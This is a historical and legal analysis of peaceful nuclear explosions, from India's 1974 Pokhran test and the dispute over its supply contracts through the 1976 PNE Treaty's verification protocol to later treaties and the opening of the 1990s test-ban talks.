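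The United States sold India 21 tons of heavy water, which slows neutrons enough for a reactor to run on natural uranium. *SRG Meeting on Indian Nuclear Developments* (Sisco, 1972), a secret briefing for the deputy secretary of state, quotes India's promise to use the heavy water for "research into and the use of atomic energy for peaceful purposes". Neither this contract nor the Canadian one mentioned explosions. Both date from 1956, the year before Project Plowshare began, so the drafters had probably not thought about peaceful nuclear explosions.

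Canada had almost no means of checking what India did with the plutonium. In February 1960 it offered India up to 100 fuel elements, on terms recorded in the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1960) after a Canadian diplomat showed them to an American official in confidence. India would keep its own accounts and inspect itself, and if Canada asked for an audit, the two countries would write the report together. The audit would cover only plutonium from Canadian fuel, although Canada conceded in its offer letter that nobody could tell it from plutonium made in Indian fuel in the same reactor.

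The American replied that Canada had no safeguards. Speaking off the record, the Canadian diplomat also disagreed with the terms, but explained that Ottawa had accepted them because India might otherwise have finished the reactor alone. If the reactor had then failed, Canada's reputation would have suffered.

### The warnings

Canadian inspectors who visited Trombay in June 1968 found data suggesting that India was moving towards a nuclear device, according to Firstpost's *US was wary of India's nuclear programme even in 1960s* (2022). India openly insisted that it was free under the contracts to use nuclear technology for "any peaceful purposes", including explosives, according to the National Security Archive.

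On 16 November 1970 the United States told the Indian Atomic Energy Commission in writing that the technology of peaceful nuclear explosives was "indistinguishable from that of nuclear weapons" and that developing such explosives was tantamount to developing weapons. The United States would therefore not accept any PNE as a peaceful use of plutonium from CIRUS. Sisco's briefing reproduces the statement.

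In October 1971 Canada's prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, told Indira Gandhi that if India used plutonium from Canadian-supplied reactors in an explosive device, Canada would "inevitably" reassess its nuclear cooperation. Gandhi dismissed the concern as "hypothetical", according to the Canadian Coalition for Nuclear Responsibility, a campaign group. The National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011) traces the Canadian warnings to a "blackout" in India's statistics on plutonium production.

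Gandhi's answer neither accepted nor rejected the Canadian interpretation. Indian officials had been more direct with the Americans, telling them that an explosive for digging a canal or a reservoir would not break the promise. By 1972, all three governments knew they disagreed about what "peaceful purposes" meant, but none of them got the contracts changed.

The suppliers had little leverage left. Washington could stop selling enriched uranium for the Tarapur power station, but India might then refuse to pay the 88 million dollars it owed for the first fuel and the construction loan. An American study suggested offering to carry out peaceful nuclear explosions for India, but Sisco's briefing advised against this because India was very unlikely to accept.

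Few records show how India decided to go ahead with the test. Raja Ramanna, the physicist who led the work on the device, said in a documentary film that the planners did not write down their decisions, to prevent leaks. George Perkovich, a historian of the Indian programme whom the National Security Archive cites, infers that scientists began building the main components in the spring of 1972 and that Gandhi approved the final preparations in September. That August, American intelligence had judged the chances of a test in the next several years to be "roughly even".

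### The explosion

The device exploded at about 8:05 a.m. at Pokhran, and All India Radio announced a successful explosion "for peaceful purposes". Two hours later India's foreign secretary, Kewal Singh, informed the American chargé d'affaires. The State Department's *Telegram 6591 From the Embassy in India to the Department of State* reports that Singh described an implosion device more than 100 metres underground. The Indian Atomic Energy Commission said it was studying the use of nuclear explosives in mining and earth-moving, and that India had no intention of making weapons.

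India first gave the yield as 10 to 15 kilotons and later settled on about 12. Foreign analysts working from seismic records usually estimated 4 to 6. P. K. Iyengar, one of the leading scientists on the project, later put the yield at 8 to 10.

### Whether India broke its promises

The explosion broke no treaty that bound India, which had stayed out of the NPT and had fired its device underground without venting.

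The contracts with Canada and the United States were the main difficulty for India, but it had a serious argument that "peaceful" meant "not military". The 1963 agreement on Tarapur supports this reading, because in it India promised to use American fuel and equipment "solely for peaceful purposes" and not for any "military purpose". This wording is most naturally read as contrasting civilian with military use, and a nuclear explosion in a copper mine would be civilian.

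India could also point out that the United States had fired its Rio Blanco shot only a year earlier, that the Soviet programme was still active, and that the NPT itself promised the benefits of PNEs. J. S. Mehta, a later Indian foreign secretary, argued in 1976 that PNEs were an internationally recognised concept and that India had every right to carry one out. American analysts had expected this defence. In a February 1972 assessment, which the Wilson Center Digital Archive summarises, they predicted that India would call a "peaceful" device consistent with its agreements.

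The contracts suppliers drafted afterwards also support India's case. In December 1974 Canada began to require that buyers use its nuclear exports only for "non-military and non-explosive purposes". When the Soviet Union sold India heavy water in 1976, it asked for a pledge that ruled out every kind of nuclear explosive. If "peaceful purposes" had already clearly excluded explosives, neither government would have needed the extra words, though lawyers sometimes add words only to prevent a dispute.

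The Americans and Canadians replied, as the NPT's sponsors had in the 1960s, that any such device was also a potential weapon. Both had said so in advance. India had received the American interpretation in writing more than three years before the test, so it could not claim to be surprised by it.

But the warnings came some 15 years after the contracts, and one party cannot change an agreement by announcing what it now takes the words to mean. The 1970 statement also relied on American obligations under the NPT, though even according to the legal annexes to Sisco's briefing, the treaty could not alter what the United States owed India. And the United States had fired the Rulison shot to produce natural gas only a year before it told India that no nuclear explosion could be peaceful. The United States could answer that it already had thousands of warheads and would learn little from one more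 explosion. That is a good reason to worry more about India's PNEs than about American ones, but the contracts did not make "peaceful" depend on how much the user would learn.

India probably had the better case on the wording, although the suppliers were right about the device. The rule the suppliers wrote in 1956 depended on purpose, but they later tried to enforce it as if purpose didn't matter. On the day of the test, David Schneider, acting head of the American embassy in New Delhi, acknowledged that India did not share the American reading. In *Indian Nuclear Explosion*, Schneider (1974) reviewed Indian officials' statements on nuclear policy and found "no dissimulation". A year earlier, Gandhi had publicly mentioned studies of the ecological and geological aspects of nuclear explosions.

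### What India intended

Few outsiders believed the explosion's only purpose was mining. Jurgensen (1974), the French ambassador, told Paris five days later that hardly anyone, even in India, took the "exclusively peaceful" description seriously.

The military was involved from the start. Pokhran was an army firing range, army engineers dug the shaft, and a defence laboratory helped make the device. This is weaker evidence of a military purpose than it looks, because the American and Soviet PNE programmes also relied on weapons designers and weapons test sites.

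India's later conduct is stronger evidence of the test's purpose. Developing nuclear explosives for mining would have required further trials and eventually a mine, but India chose no site for a civil project and did not test again until 1998. It carried out the 1998 tests on the same range and described them as part of a weapons programme.

Older Indian records also suggest an interest in nuclear weapons. *NPT@50*, a study by the Indian defence institute IDSA, finds that India rejected the NPT partly to keep open the option of building them. The National Interest's *The Recent Declassification of India's Secret 'Long Telegram'* describes papers from the late 1960s that show Indian strategists worrying about China's repeated nuclear tests. These documents show why officials wanted the option of nuclear weapons, but not that Gandhi had chosen to build them by 1974.

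The best-known admission came from Ramanna, who told the Press Trust of India in 1997 that the Pokhran test "was a bomb" and had not been all that peaceful. According to Dawn, Joseph Cirincione of the Carnegie Endowment went further in 2006, writing that India now admits it tested a weapon design. Ramanna's remark deserves weight because he led the work, but he also compared the device to a gun, which is the same gun whether someone shoots at a person or at the ground. That comparison describes the device and doesn't establish what Gandhi wanted it for.

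Some evidence supports the official account. When Prime Minister Lal Bahadur Shastri approved preliminary work in 1964, he told parliament about using nuclear devices to build big tunnels. Ramanna and a colleague presented measurements from the explosion to an IAEA panel on PNEs in January 1975. India's government also made no basic decision to produce weapons until the 1980s, according to the National Security Archive, although American intelligence thought in August 1974 that a covert weapons programme was likely.

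Prestige explains most of this better than either mining or an immediate wish for weapons. State Department analysts had written in 1972 that India's strongest incentive to test might be the status of a nuclear power. On the day of the explosion, the American embassy pointed to Gandhi's domestic troubles and India's need to "be taken seriously". A successful explosion met that need and kept the weapons option open without committing Gandhi to it. That August, India's upper house, the Rajya Sabha (1974), heard the view that it would be "suicidal" for the government to confine itself to peaceful uses. The explosion could satisfy both people who wanted a bomb and people who did not, but "peaceful purposes" was a poor description of a test that demonstrated India's nuclear capability and preserved its option to build weapons.

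### What an inspector could have found at Pokhran

An inspector at Pokhran could have measured the explosion's yield and depth, surveyed the crater and checked for escaping radioactivity. Eleven days after the test, Milo Nordyke of Livermore attempted a similar assessment from California. According to the National Security Archive's *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb* (2006), he accepted India's figures for depth and yield and concluded from the crater and the lack of venting that the device had probably exploded in hard, dry rock. This was consistent with India's account, because a peaceful nuclear explosion might be used to excavate such rock, but it was also consistent with a weapon test.

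The Indian team seems to have buried its device at a depth that would interest someone studying craters. Indian scientists reported 107 metres, which for 12 kilotons gives a scaled depth (depth adjusted for yield) of about 52, close to the 47 of the Soviet cratering shot at Sary-Uzen. The usual American rule for containing an underground weapon test would have put a 12-kiloton device about 280 metres down. If the yield was five kilotons, however, the scaled depth was about 67, which is less suited to excavation. The team was also digging its shaft in secret, which gave it practical reasons to stop at a shallower depth.

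Access to the device would not have helped much to settle the dispute over its purpose. According to the 1972 American intelligence estimate, there was no technical distinction between a simple device for military use and one for peaceful use, and a test labelled peaceful would give India a limited weapons capability as "an inescapable by-product".

Inspectors would have been more useful at Trombay, where they could have kept accounts of the plutonium from CIRUS, shown that some was missing and perhaps raised the alarm before the test. Canada would then have had proof that India was preparing an explosion, but it would still have had to show that its contract prohibited one. Gandhi herself may not yet have decided whether the device would lead to weapons. If she had not, even a full search of her government's files would not have settled what India intended.

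### How the suppliers responded

The first American reaction was mild. In Geneva on 21 May, the American delegate restated his country's opposition to proliferation, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation, 'Indian Nuclear Explosion'* (1974) records that in June Secretary of State Henry Kissinger admitted to the Canadian foreign minister that the safeguards on American supplies had also been "lousy".

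Canada suspended nuclear cooperation with India at once. The two governments initialled an agreement on new terms in March 1976, but Canada ended cooperation permanently two months later. India's programme continued with heavy water from the Soviet Union, and Indian engineers built more reactors of the Canadian type without Canadian help. Canada also asked Pakistan to promise that plutonium from its Canadian reactor would never be used in an explosive, and ended cooperation when Pakistan refused.

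The main exporters of nuclear technology began meeting in London in 1975 to agree on common rules, and became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Their guidelines, published in 1978, required a buyer to give a formal assurance excluding any use that would result in a nuclear explosive device. This closed the gap in the CIRUS contract, because the buyer now promised not to make any nuclear explosive and a supplier no longer had to prove that an explosion was military.

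India's test also affected NPT membership, at first by weakening support for the treaty. O'Mahoney (2020), in *The smiling Buddha effect*, found that the treaty's opponents in Italy and Japan used the explosion to argue against ratifying it. In June 1974 the Japanese prime minister said ratification was under serious reconsideration.

The United States had done little to persuade other countries to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). In 1969 President Nixon forbade his officials to pressure them, and in 1972 he told the Japanese prime minister that Japan might take its time over the treaty, which would keep potential enemies worried. Five days after the Indian explosion, Kissinger ordered a review of this policy. Winston Lord, the State Department's head of policy planning, argued for the treaty partly because it specifically banned peaceful explosions. American officials then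 began to hint that countries inside the NPT would find it easier to get nuclear fuel and credit.

Canada was blunter, telling Italy that it would consider supplying uranium only after Italy had ratified the NPT. Italy ratified in May 1975, and Prime Minister Aldo Moro explained privately that Western suppliers had "unmistakably conditioned their deliveries to our ratification of the NPT". In January 1975 Canada told South Korea that it would not sell it a reactor unless it ratified, and South Korea did so in April. O'Mahoney found that a Canadian diplomat had learned of President Park's decision on 26 February. Many scholars credit the ratification to American pressure, because members of Congress moved to hold up a loan, but they did so only in March. Japan ratified in June 1976, after Kissinger had made clear that Washington now wanted it to.

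The Indian test was only one cause of these ratifications. The oil crisis had made Italy and Japan anxious about nuclear fuel, and Japan was also negotiating over safeguards. The West German and Dutch parliaments had approved the treaty before India's explosion. A government could also ratify the treaty and still pursue nuclear weapons, as South Korea did in secret until December 1976. But ratification bound all these countries to a rule under which they could not explode a nuclear device, as India had, and defend it as peaceful.

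### South Africa

South Africa's nuclear weapons programme also started as research on PNEs. In 1971 the minister of mines approved a study of nuclear explosives for mining, and by 1974 scientists at the Atomic Energy Board had concluded that they could build one. Prime Minister John Vorster then approved further work and a test site in the Kalahari Desert.

In August 1977 a Soviet satellite photographed South Africa's test site, and Moscow alerted Washington. President Carter announced that South Africa had promised not to develop nuclear explosives for any purpose, "either peaceful or as a weapon". India had called its 1974 test peaceful, so Carter had good reason to want the promise to cover both. South Africa abandoned its plan to use the site but broke the promise by building six nuclear weapons. It dismantled them around 1990 and joined the NPT in 1991.

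President F. W. de Klerk disclosed South Africa's nuclear weapons programme in March 1993 and dated the decision to build a deterrent to 1974. Waldo Stumpf, who ran the state's Atomic Energy Corporation, wrote that the work approved in 1974 was still for peaceful explosions and that the government turned to weapons in about 1977. Although both men had access to the programme's officials and no longer had weapons to conceal, they disagreed by about three years on when the programme became military.

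## Attempts to verify peaceful purpose, 1974 to 1991

On 3 July 1974, less than seven weeks after India's test, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which forbade underground nuclear weapon tests above 150 kilotons. The limit did not apply to peaceful nuclear explosions. A government could therefore have fired a 500-kiloton device on the route of a canal, declared the explosion peaceful and complied with the treaty, while learning how a 500-kiloton warhead performed.

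### Why the weapon-test limit needed a companion treaty

Both governments knew about this gap but had no time to close it. The National Academies' *Nuclear Test Bans*, a chapter on the history of the test-ban talks, explains that the two governments wanted an agreement ready for a summit in Moscow, and that the Watergate scandal gave President Nixon an extra motive. A high threshold suited both governments because it avoided most arguments about verification.

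Peaceful nuclear explosions (PNEs) would have revived those arguments. The Soviet Union was apparently considering nuclear excavation to divert northern rivers south, and weapon designers could use a genuine engineering project to test a warhead. The negotiators therefore left PNEs to a separate agreement. *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*, a 1976 White House release from the Ford Library, says the weapon-test treaty "would have been incomplete" without that agreement.

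Single explosions were simple to deal with because the same 150-kiloton limit could apply to weapon tests and PNEs. Canals were harder because engineers would dig one by firing a row of devices almost together, and the total yield of a long row could be far above 150 kilotons. Distant seismographs may record the row as one large disturbance. If the engineers had announced five explosions of 100 kilotons, they could have fired one of 300 and two of 100 instead without changing the total.

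Geology made even a single explosion's yield hard to judge from abroad, because the seismic signal depends on the surrounding rock. According to the National Academies, dry loose sediment may transmit only a tenth as much of the energy as hard rock. For weapon test sites, each government had agreed to provide geological data and the results of two calibration explosions, so that the other could convert signals into yields. Soviet PNEs took place all over the country, in rock for which nobody had such data, so someone would have to measure the larger ones on site.

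### What the treaty and its protocol required

Negotiations on the companion treaty began in Moscow in October 1974 and took 18 months. Gerald Ford and Leonid Brezhnev signed the result, the PNE Treaty, on 28 May 1976. Its main prohibitions are in Article III, which FAS's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1976), a copy kept by the Federation of American Scientists, gives in full. The two countries could not carry out:

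- a single explosion above 150 kilotons;
- a group explosion with a total yield above 1,500 kilotons;
- a group explosion above 150 kilotons in total, unless the other side could identify each explosion in it and determine its yield;
- any explosion that "does not carry out a peaceful application";
- any explosion that broke the Limited Test Ban Treaty, the NPT or another agreement in force for that country.

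Explosions count as a group if each follows the last within five seconds and straight lines of up to 40 kilometres each can connect their sites. In the treaty, the two governments also agreed to consider single explosions above 150 kilotons later, so they had not permanently ruled out larger civil devices.

The treaty never defines a "peaceful application", but an agreed statement of 13 May 1976 excludes two things from the term. The first is the development testing of nuclear explosives, which may take place only at weapon test sites. The second is any explosion that involves facilities, instruments or procedures used only for testing weapons or their effects. This made the exemption narrower than it had been under Plowshare. In the 1960s, Livermore's designers tested cleaner explosives intended for digging canals, but those shots would have counted as weapon tests under the 1976 statement.

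A protocol, reproduced in FAS's *Protocol to the Treaty*, set out what each side had to disclose and when it had to admit observers. More requirements applied as the planned total yield rose.

| Planned total yield | What the protocol added at this level |
|---|---|
| Any | Advance notice of purpose, place, date, yield and rock type; firing time to the second; a report within 90 days |
| Over 50 kilotons | The number of explosives, and the yield, position, depth and timing of each |
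| Over 75 kilotons | The water table, the rock layers and the properties of the rock around each explosive |
| Over 100 kilotons | A detailed map and the purpose of each facility on the site; observers, if both sides thought them necessary to confirm the yield |
| Over 150 kilotons | Observers by right, who could measure the yield of each explosion |
| Over 500 kilotons | A temporary network of seismic stations around the site |

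Most of the PNEs carried out by then would have required no observers. Gasbuggy, Taiga and Rio Blanco all had total yields below 100 kilotons, and so did each of the unexplained Soviet shots on the Mangyshlak Plateau. For explosions of this size, the other government would have had only a written statement of purpose and its own satellite and seismic data. Sedan and Chagan were large enough to allow observers if both governments agreed.

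The treaty therefore required the most inspection for the explosions most likely to hide a breach of the 150-kiloton yield limit. A small explosion under a gas field could be a weapon test just as easily as a large one, but it would not exceed that limit.

### A worked example

If Soviet engineers had wanted to deepen part of a canal route, they could not have used a 200-kiloton device, because it exceeded the limit for a single explosion. Neither inspection nor evidence of a civil purpose would have made it permissible.

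The treaty permits five 100-kiloton devices to be fired within a few seconds of each other, but only if the United States can identify and measure every explosion. This condition applies because their total of 500 kilotons, though below the ceiling of 1,500, is above 150.

The engineers send the Americans the project's purpose, location and planned yield at least 180 days before they start to lower the explosives, and full details at least 60 days before. Each device's depth in metres must be at least 30 times the 3.4th root of its yield in kilotons, which is about 116 metres for 100 kilotons. This scaled depth of 30 is shallower than the 42 at Chagan, so the protocol easily allows explosions that form craters. The Limited Test Ban Treaty would still forbid the explosion if its debris crossed a border.

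Up to 12 Americans may then come to the site, starting 20 days before the engineers lower the first device. They examine rock samples, check the depth of each device and watch the crew fill the holes. The crew also installs an electrical sensor in each hole to record how fast the shock wave spreads through the nearby rock. A more powerful explosion drives a faster shock, so each device's yield can be calculated from this record without distant seismographs.

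To keep the five explosions from spoiling each other's measurements, the protocol requires at least 46 metres between one 100-kiloton device and the sensor for another, and it limits the delay between shots according to the distance. At 200 metres the delay can be at most about 26 milliseconds, so that the shock from one explosion does not reach the next sensor too early.

If the engineers fired the same five devices ten seconds apart, the treaty would count them as five separate 100-kiloton explosions, none of which would require observers. Distant seismographs could presumably separate the signals. But a row of charges excavates best when they go off together, so an engineer who wanted a canal would normally have to accept observers.

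Neither side trusted the other's equipment. If the Americans brought their own equipment, they had to deliver two identical sets in sealed containers. The Soviet hosts would choose one set for the Americans to use and could keep the other for up to 30 days after the explosion, long enough to search it for hidden instruments. The hosts also took all the photographs, with instant cameras that the Americans supplied, and each side received a copy.

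### What inspectors could learn about the device

The protocol does not let observers find out what kind of device they are watching. They may not "have or seek access by physical, visual or technical means" to the inside of its canister, to design documents or to the firing equipment. The agreed statement forbids testing new designs at engineering sites, but observers cannot tell a new design from an old one without looking inside the canister.

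The secrecy was deliberate. During the earlier test-ban talks, Plowshare's supporters had realised that a rule requiring each side to open its devices would stop the programme. The Latin American treaty of 1967 went further by letting observers check whether the device itself matches the information its owner has declared, as the NPT Briefing Book's *Nuclear-Weapon-Free Zone Treaties* (2026) shows. Nobody ever carried out an explosion under that article, so it is unknown how much an owner would have let the observers see.

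Looking inside a device would have revealed some differences in packaging, which an engineer could remove. A warhead has to fit a missile, bomb or shell and survive a rough journey, while an engineering device has to fit down a borehole and withstand heat and pressure. The U.S. Department of State's account of the treaty gives the American view that there is "no essential distinction" between the technology of a weapon and that of a peaceful device.

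Low-fission excavation devices are the best evidence against this view. Livermore designed them to leave very little radioactive debris, and few military users would accept a more complicated warhead just to reduce fallout. Inspectors could have analysed the debris to measure how much of the energy came from fission, perhaps without learning the rest of the design. An unusually low share would have supported the owner's claim that the device was meant for excavation.

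However, a low-fission device still uses a fission explosive to set off the fusion fuel, so a government that owns one already has a bomb. Weapon designers also had reason to want a large share of fusion, because it produces many of the neutrons in weapons with enhanced neutron emission. The National Academies mention designers' interest in such weapons for use against tanks and troops.

Not all peaceful devices were low-fission either. Fusion fuel leaves tritium, which had contaminated the gas from the American wells, so engineers working on gas stimulation wanted less fusion, while those digging craters wanted more. An agreement that allowed only low-fission devices would have excluded gas stimulation. The narrow device that Livermore developed for gas wells would also have fitted inside an 8-inch artillery shell, a size for which the United States already had nuclear warheads.

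### What inspectors could learn about the event

Inspectors could learn far more about the explosion than about the device. Under the protocol's full measures, they would know the explosion's location, time, depth and yield. Seismologists could also tell an explosion from most earthquakes, partly because explosions put less of their energy into surface waves. None of these measurements depends on the explosion's purpose, so a weapon test of the same yield in the same rock would produce the same results.

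Observers could learn more from the surroundings. When the yield exceeded 150 kilotons, they could visit places within ten kilometres of the explosives to confirm that local circumstances fitted the stated purpose. At Urtabulak, inspectors would have seen the burning gas well. A row of devices along a surveyed canal would also have been convincing, as would a salt cavity with pipes and a gas company waiting to use it. In such cases an outsider could tell a real engineering project from a pretext, so peaceful and military explosions do not look alike in every respect.

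But an explosion with a real civil purpose could also be a weapon test. The engineers at Urtabulak could have put out the fire with an untested warhead. Inspectors could confirm that a PNE had a civil use, but to verify a test ban they would have had to rule out any military use.

The rule about instruments partly addressed this problem. At a weapon test, scientists place detectors near the device to record its radiation in the first moments, which helps them understand why a design succeeded or failed. Keeping such detectors away from a canal or gas field made a PNE less useful as a weapon test. Observers had a reasonable chance of enforcing the rule where they could watch the hole, but not at the smaller explosions, which they had no right to attend.

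### What the owner could learn from firing it

Even without special instruments, the owner would learn whether the device worked and roughly how powerful it was. Under the protocol, both sides received copies of the data from the observers' sensors, so the inspection that confirmed compliance with the yield limit also gave the owner a more accurate measurement of the device's yield.

How much a government would gain from a peaceful explosion depends on what it already knows. A government without a bomb would gain most from its first successful explosion. The United States and the Soviet Union had tested hundreds of devices and would have gained much less. According to the National Academies, the debate over a complete test ban was largely about whether old warheads would remain reliable and whether the laboratories could keep their skilled designers. A PNE programme could have helped with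 both, because each explosion would show that a stored device still worked and would give its designers a reason to stay.

The two governments saw "no essential distinction" between peaceful devices and weapons, but they could still write rules for peaceful ones because in the 1970s they were free to test weapons of up to 150 kilotons at their own test sites. They could learn little from a PNE of the same size that they could not learn there legally and with better instruments. According to the State Department's account, the protocol aimed to prevent weapon-related benefits "precluded by the Threshold Test Ban Treaty". For this, inspectors had to verify yield, which they could measure, and did not have to prove intent.

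A complete ban on weapon tests would have removed that safety margin. A PNE of any yield would then have given the country conducting it knowledge that it could not legally get any other way. Measuring the explosion would no longer have protected the ban, because inspectors would have had to establish that designers had learned nothing useful for weapons, and no instrument could measure that.

Governments could have reduced the problem by allowing only one old, proven design, if they had found a way to check that each device matched it without revealing its secrets. Plowshare's supporters had once proposed a fixed quota of peaceful shots for each side, which would at least have limited how much anyone learned. Under either scheme, a nuclear power would have gained little from each explosion. The argument that peaceful and military explosions are indistinguishable is therefore weaker for the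 occasional use of an old Soviet device than for India's first explosion. Still, any such scheme would have weakened a complete ban for the sake of a technology with few customers, and other states would have asked why only the nuclear powers could use it.

### From inspection to a moratorium

Some supporters of a complete test ban disliked the PNE Treaty because, they told the Senate and the public, writing PNEs into a treaty would make them harder to prohibit later and would encourage other countries to want them. In a message quoted by the State Department, Ford asked the Senate to approve the treaty and promised further work towards a ban on all weapon tests. He said that controls on PNEs must be "consistent with such a ban", but the inspection rules he was submitting could not meet that condition.

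The problem became urgent in 1977, when President Carter's administration revived the idea of a complete ban. American, Soviet and British negotiators began talks in Geneva that autumn. The Soviet Union had the most to lose because it had the only large PNE programme, but in November Brezhnev offered a moratorium on peaceful explosions alongside a ban on weapon tests.

The negotiators wrote this into a draft protocol that would have stopped all PNEs for as long as the treaty lasted, reportedly three years, unless the parties agreed sooner on a way to prevent anyone from gaining military information through them. The drafters were right to base this condition on knowledge instead of requiring a device that differed from a weapon or better proof that a project was real, because neither would have stopped the owner from learning. They kept the ban on weapon tests as the main rule and moved PNEs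 from permitted to suspended, an arrangement that one government tried to revive in 1996.

The moratorium let both sides postpone their disagreement, since Soviet officials could avoid giving up PNEs permanently without American officials having to accept explosions while the treaty was in force. According to the National Academies, it is unclear whether Soviet leaders mainly wanted to quieten supporters of PNEs at home or seriously hoped to resume them. Soviet engineers kept firing devices during the talks, which suggests that the programme still had influential backers. The offer would not have restricted the programme until a treaty took effect.

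The talks produced no treaty. The Carter administration delayed hard decisions because it feared losing Senate votes for a separate agreement on strategic missiles, and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan then ended most hope of progress. The talks stopped after Ronald Reagan's election in 1980. The negotiators had avoided defining a "nuclear weapons test explosion", although both countries were studying how to generate power from very small fusion explosions in laboratories. Banning large PNEs would not have settled whether the laboratory explosions were allowed.

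In 1982 the Soviet Union submitted an outline treaty to the United Nations that again paired a ban on weapon tests with a moratorium on PNEs. This time the treaty could have lasted indefinitely, and the moratorium would have lasted as long as the treaty unless someone found an acceptable way to conduct peaceful explosions. Six years earlier, the Soviet Union had defended group explosions with a combined yield of up to 1.5 megatons.

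Meanwhile the 1976 treaty remained unratified, although both governments said they would observe its limits. American officials wanted stronger verification, and the two sides eventually negotiated a new protocol. It required each country to give notice of any planned explosion above 35 kilotons so that the other could decide whether to measure or inspect it. The protocol also restricted explosions in large cavities, which can muffle the seismic signal.

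The new protocol determined which rules applied to an explosion by its location, which the two governments could verify, rather than by its stated purpose. All underground nuclear explosions outside the national test sites "shall be considered" peaceful for the treaty's purposes. Any explosion at a test site fell under the weapon-test treaty. A government therefore could not avoid inspection by saying that an explosion in a gas field was a weapon test. The yield limit for a single explosion was 150 kilotons in both places.

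Both treaties entered into force on 11 December 1990. By then both countries had stopped conducting PNEs, so inspectors never applied the PNE Treaty's rules to a peaceful explosion. Nobody knows how well the measurements would have worked at a remote canal site, or how the two governments would have handled a dispute over whether a project was genuinely peaceful.

### Treaties that stopped asking about purpose

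States without nuclear weapons had little reason to wait for the superpowers to find a way to verify peaceful purpose. On 6 August 1985, at Rarotonga in the Cook Islands, members of the South Pacific Forum opened for signature a treaty that created a nuclear-free zone. The treaty defines a nuclear explosive device as any nuclear weapon or other explosive device capable of releasing nuclear energy, "irrespective of the purpose for which it could be used". Parties may not make, acquire, possess or control one inside or outside the zone.

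The Latin American definition of a nuclear weapon requires characteristics suited to war, which had allowed Brazil and Argentina to claim a right to peaceful devices. Under the South Pacific wording, an inspector needs to know only whether the device can release nuclear energy explosively. Australia and New Zealand gave up little by accepting the new definition, because both had already renounced such devices under the NPT and Australia had long since dropped its plan for a nuclear-dug harbour.

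Brazil and Argentina gave up more. Both had resisted the NPT as discriminatory, and neither was yet fully bound by the Latin American treaty. Brazil's 1988 constitution permits only peaceful nuclear activities, but that wording alone did not settle whether an explosion could be peaceful. In July 1991 the two countries' foreign ministers signed an agreement in Guadalajara, Mexico, committing them to what its official English title calls the "exclusively peaceful use of nuclear energy" (IAEA, *Agreement between the Republic of Argentina and the Federative Republic of Brazil*, 1991).

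In the first article of their 1991 agreement, Argentina and Brazil renounce nuclear weapons and other nuclear explosives in separate paragraphs, and give a reason only for renouncing the other explosives. In the third paragraph of the Portuguese text, published by FUNAG (1991), the Brazilian foreign ministry's research foundation, they state that "não existe, atualmente, distinção técnica possível" ("no technical distinction is at present possible") between nuclear explosive devices for peaceful purposes and those intended for war. They therefore also undertake not to test, use, make or acquire any nuclear explosive device.

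The United States and the Soviet Union had used this argument against Brazil and Argentina in the 1960s. The two South American countries had rejected it in a treaty that exempted the nuclear powers, but now accepted it in a treaty of their own that placed equal obligations on both.

However, the renunciation applies only "enquanto persista a referida limitação técnica" (as long as that technical limitation lasts). If somebody invented a nuclear explosive that could not serve as a weapon, either government could argue that the reason for the ban no longer applied. The South Pacific definition has no such condition, because it does not depend on whether anyone can tell peaceful devices from weapons.

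The two countries kept some purpose-based rules. *The Denuclearization of Brazil and Argentina* (Goldemberg, Feu Alvim and Mafra, 2018) reports that they accepted the ban on peaceful explosions but insisted on keeping the right to nuclear propulsion. Article III of the agreement protects that right, expressly includes submarines and calls their propulsion a peaceful application. The technical reason for banning peaceful explosives does not apply to a naval reactor, even when it powers a warship, because it does not release its energy explosively.

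Brazil and Argentina set up a joint agency, ABACC, to verify the agreement. It accounted for all nuclear material in both countries and checked that neither diverted it to weapons or other nuclear explosive devices. If uranium or plutonium went missing, ABACC's inspectors could report the loss without having to establish whether the material was meant for a weapon or a peaceful explosion.

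## How the 1996 test-ban treaty came to cover peaceful explosions

In January 1994 the Conference on Disarmament, a body of 38 states that meets in Geneva, began negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests. China wanted to keep peaceful nuclear explosions legal, though the issue looked minor because nobody had set one off for more than five years. The Conference decides by consensus, so any member could hold up the treaty.

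*Unfinished Business*, a 2009 history by Rebecca Johnson published by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), is the fullest account of the talks. Johnson reported on the negotiations from Geneva and argued at the time against any exception for peaceful nuclear explosions. She is therefore well informed but not neutral, which matters most where she credits campaigners with changing delegates' minds.

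### How small an explosion to ban

The nuclear powers spent the first year and a half of the talks arguing about how much nuclear energy a permitted test could release. Each government had its own limit in mind. Weapon designers can fire a modified warhead that releases only a trace of nuclear energy, which they call a hydronuclear experiment. Johnson's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (Acronym Institute, 1996), written during the talks, describes what each of the five recognised nuclear powers wanted to keep. The sizes below are equivalent weights of TNT.

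| State | Largest explosion it reportedly wanted to keep | Other exemption it sought |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.8 kilograms | An easy way to leave the treaty after ten years |
| Britain | 40 to 50 kilograms | Safety tests "in exceptional circumstances" |
| Russia | 10 tons | None listed |
| France | 100 to 300 tons | Safety tests "in exceptional circumstances" |
| China | Officially none; hundreds of tons if the others kept a threshold | PNEs |

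Britain and France proposed an exemption for safety tests, which would have let a government explode a warhead to check or improve its safety. Like the exemption for peaceful nuclear explosions, it depended on the purpose of the explosion. The other nuclear powers objected, apparently because nobody could verify that a government was not also using such a test to improve the warhead's design. India and Pakistan answered that a government should scrap a weapon it thought unsafe. Britain and France withdrew the proposal in April 1995.

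The threshold took longer to settle. In 1994 some non-nuclear states had been willing to overlook hydronuclear experiments, and supporters argued that a ban on very small explosions would be too hard to verify anyway. In 1995 opponents cited the same difficulty as a reason to ban the experiments. The Americans ran them underground at the Nevada test site, where the preparations could look like those for a full test, so a state might use such experiments to hide its development of small new weapons. Two physicists at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, added that an explosion of 100 to 200 tons would let designers study fusion in a new warhead. France wanted explosions of about that size to remain permitted.

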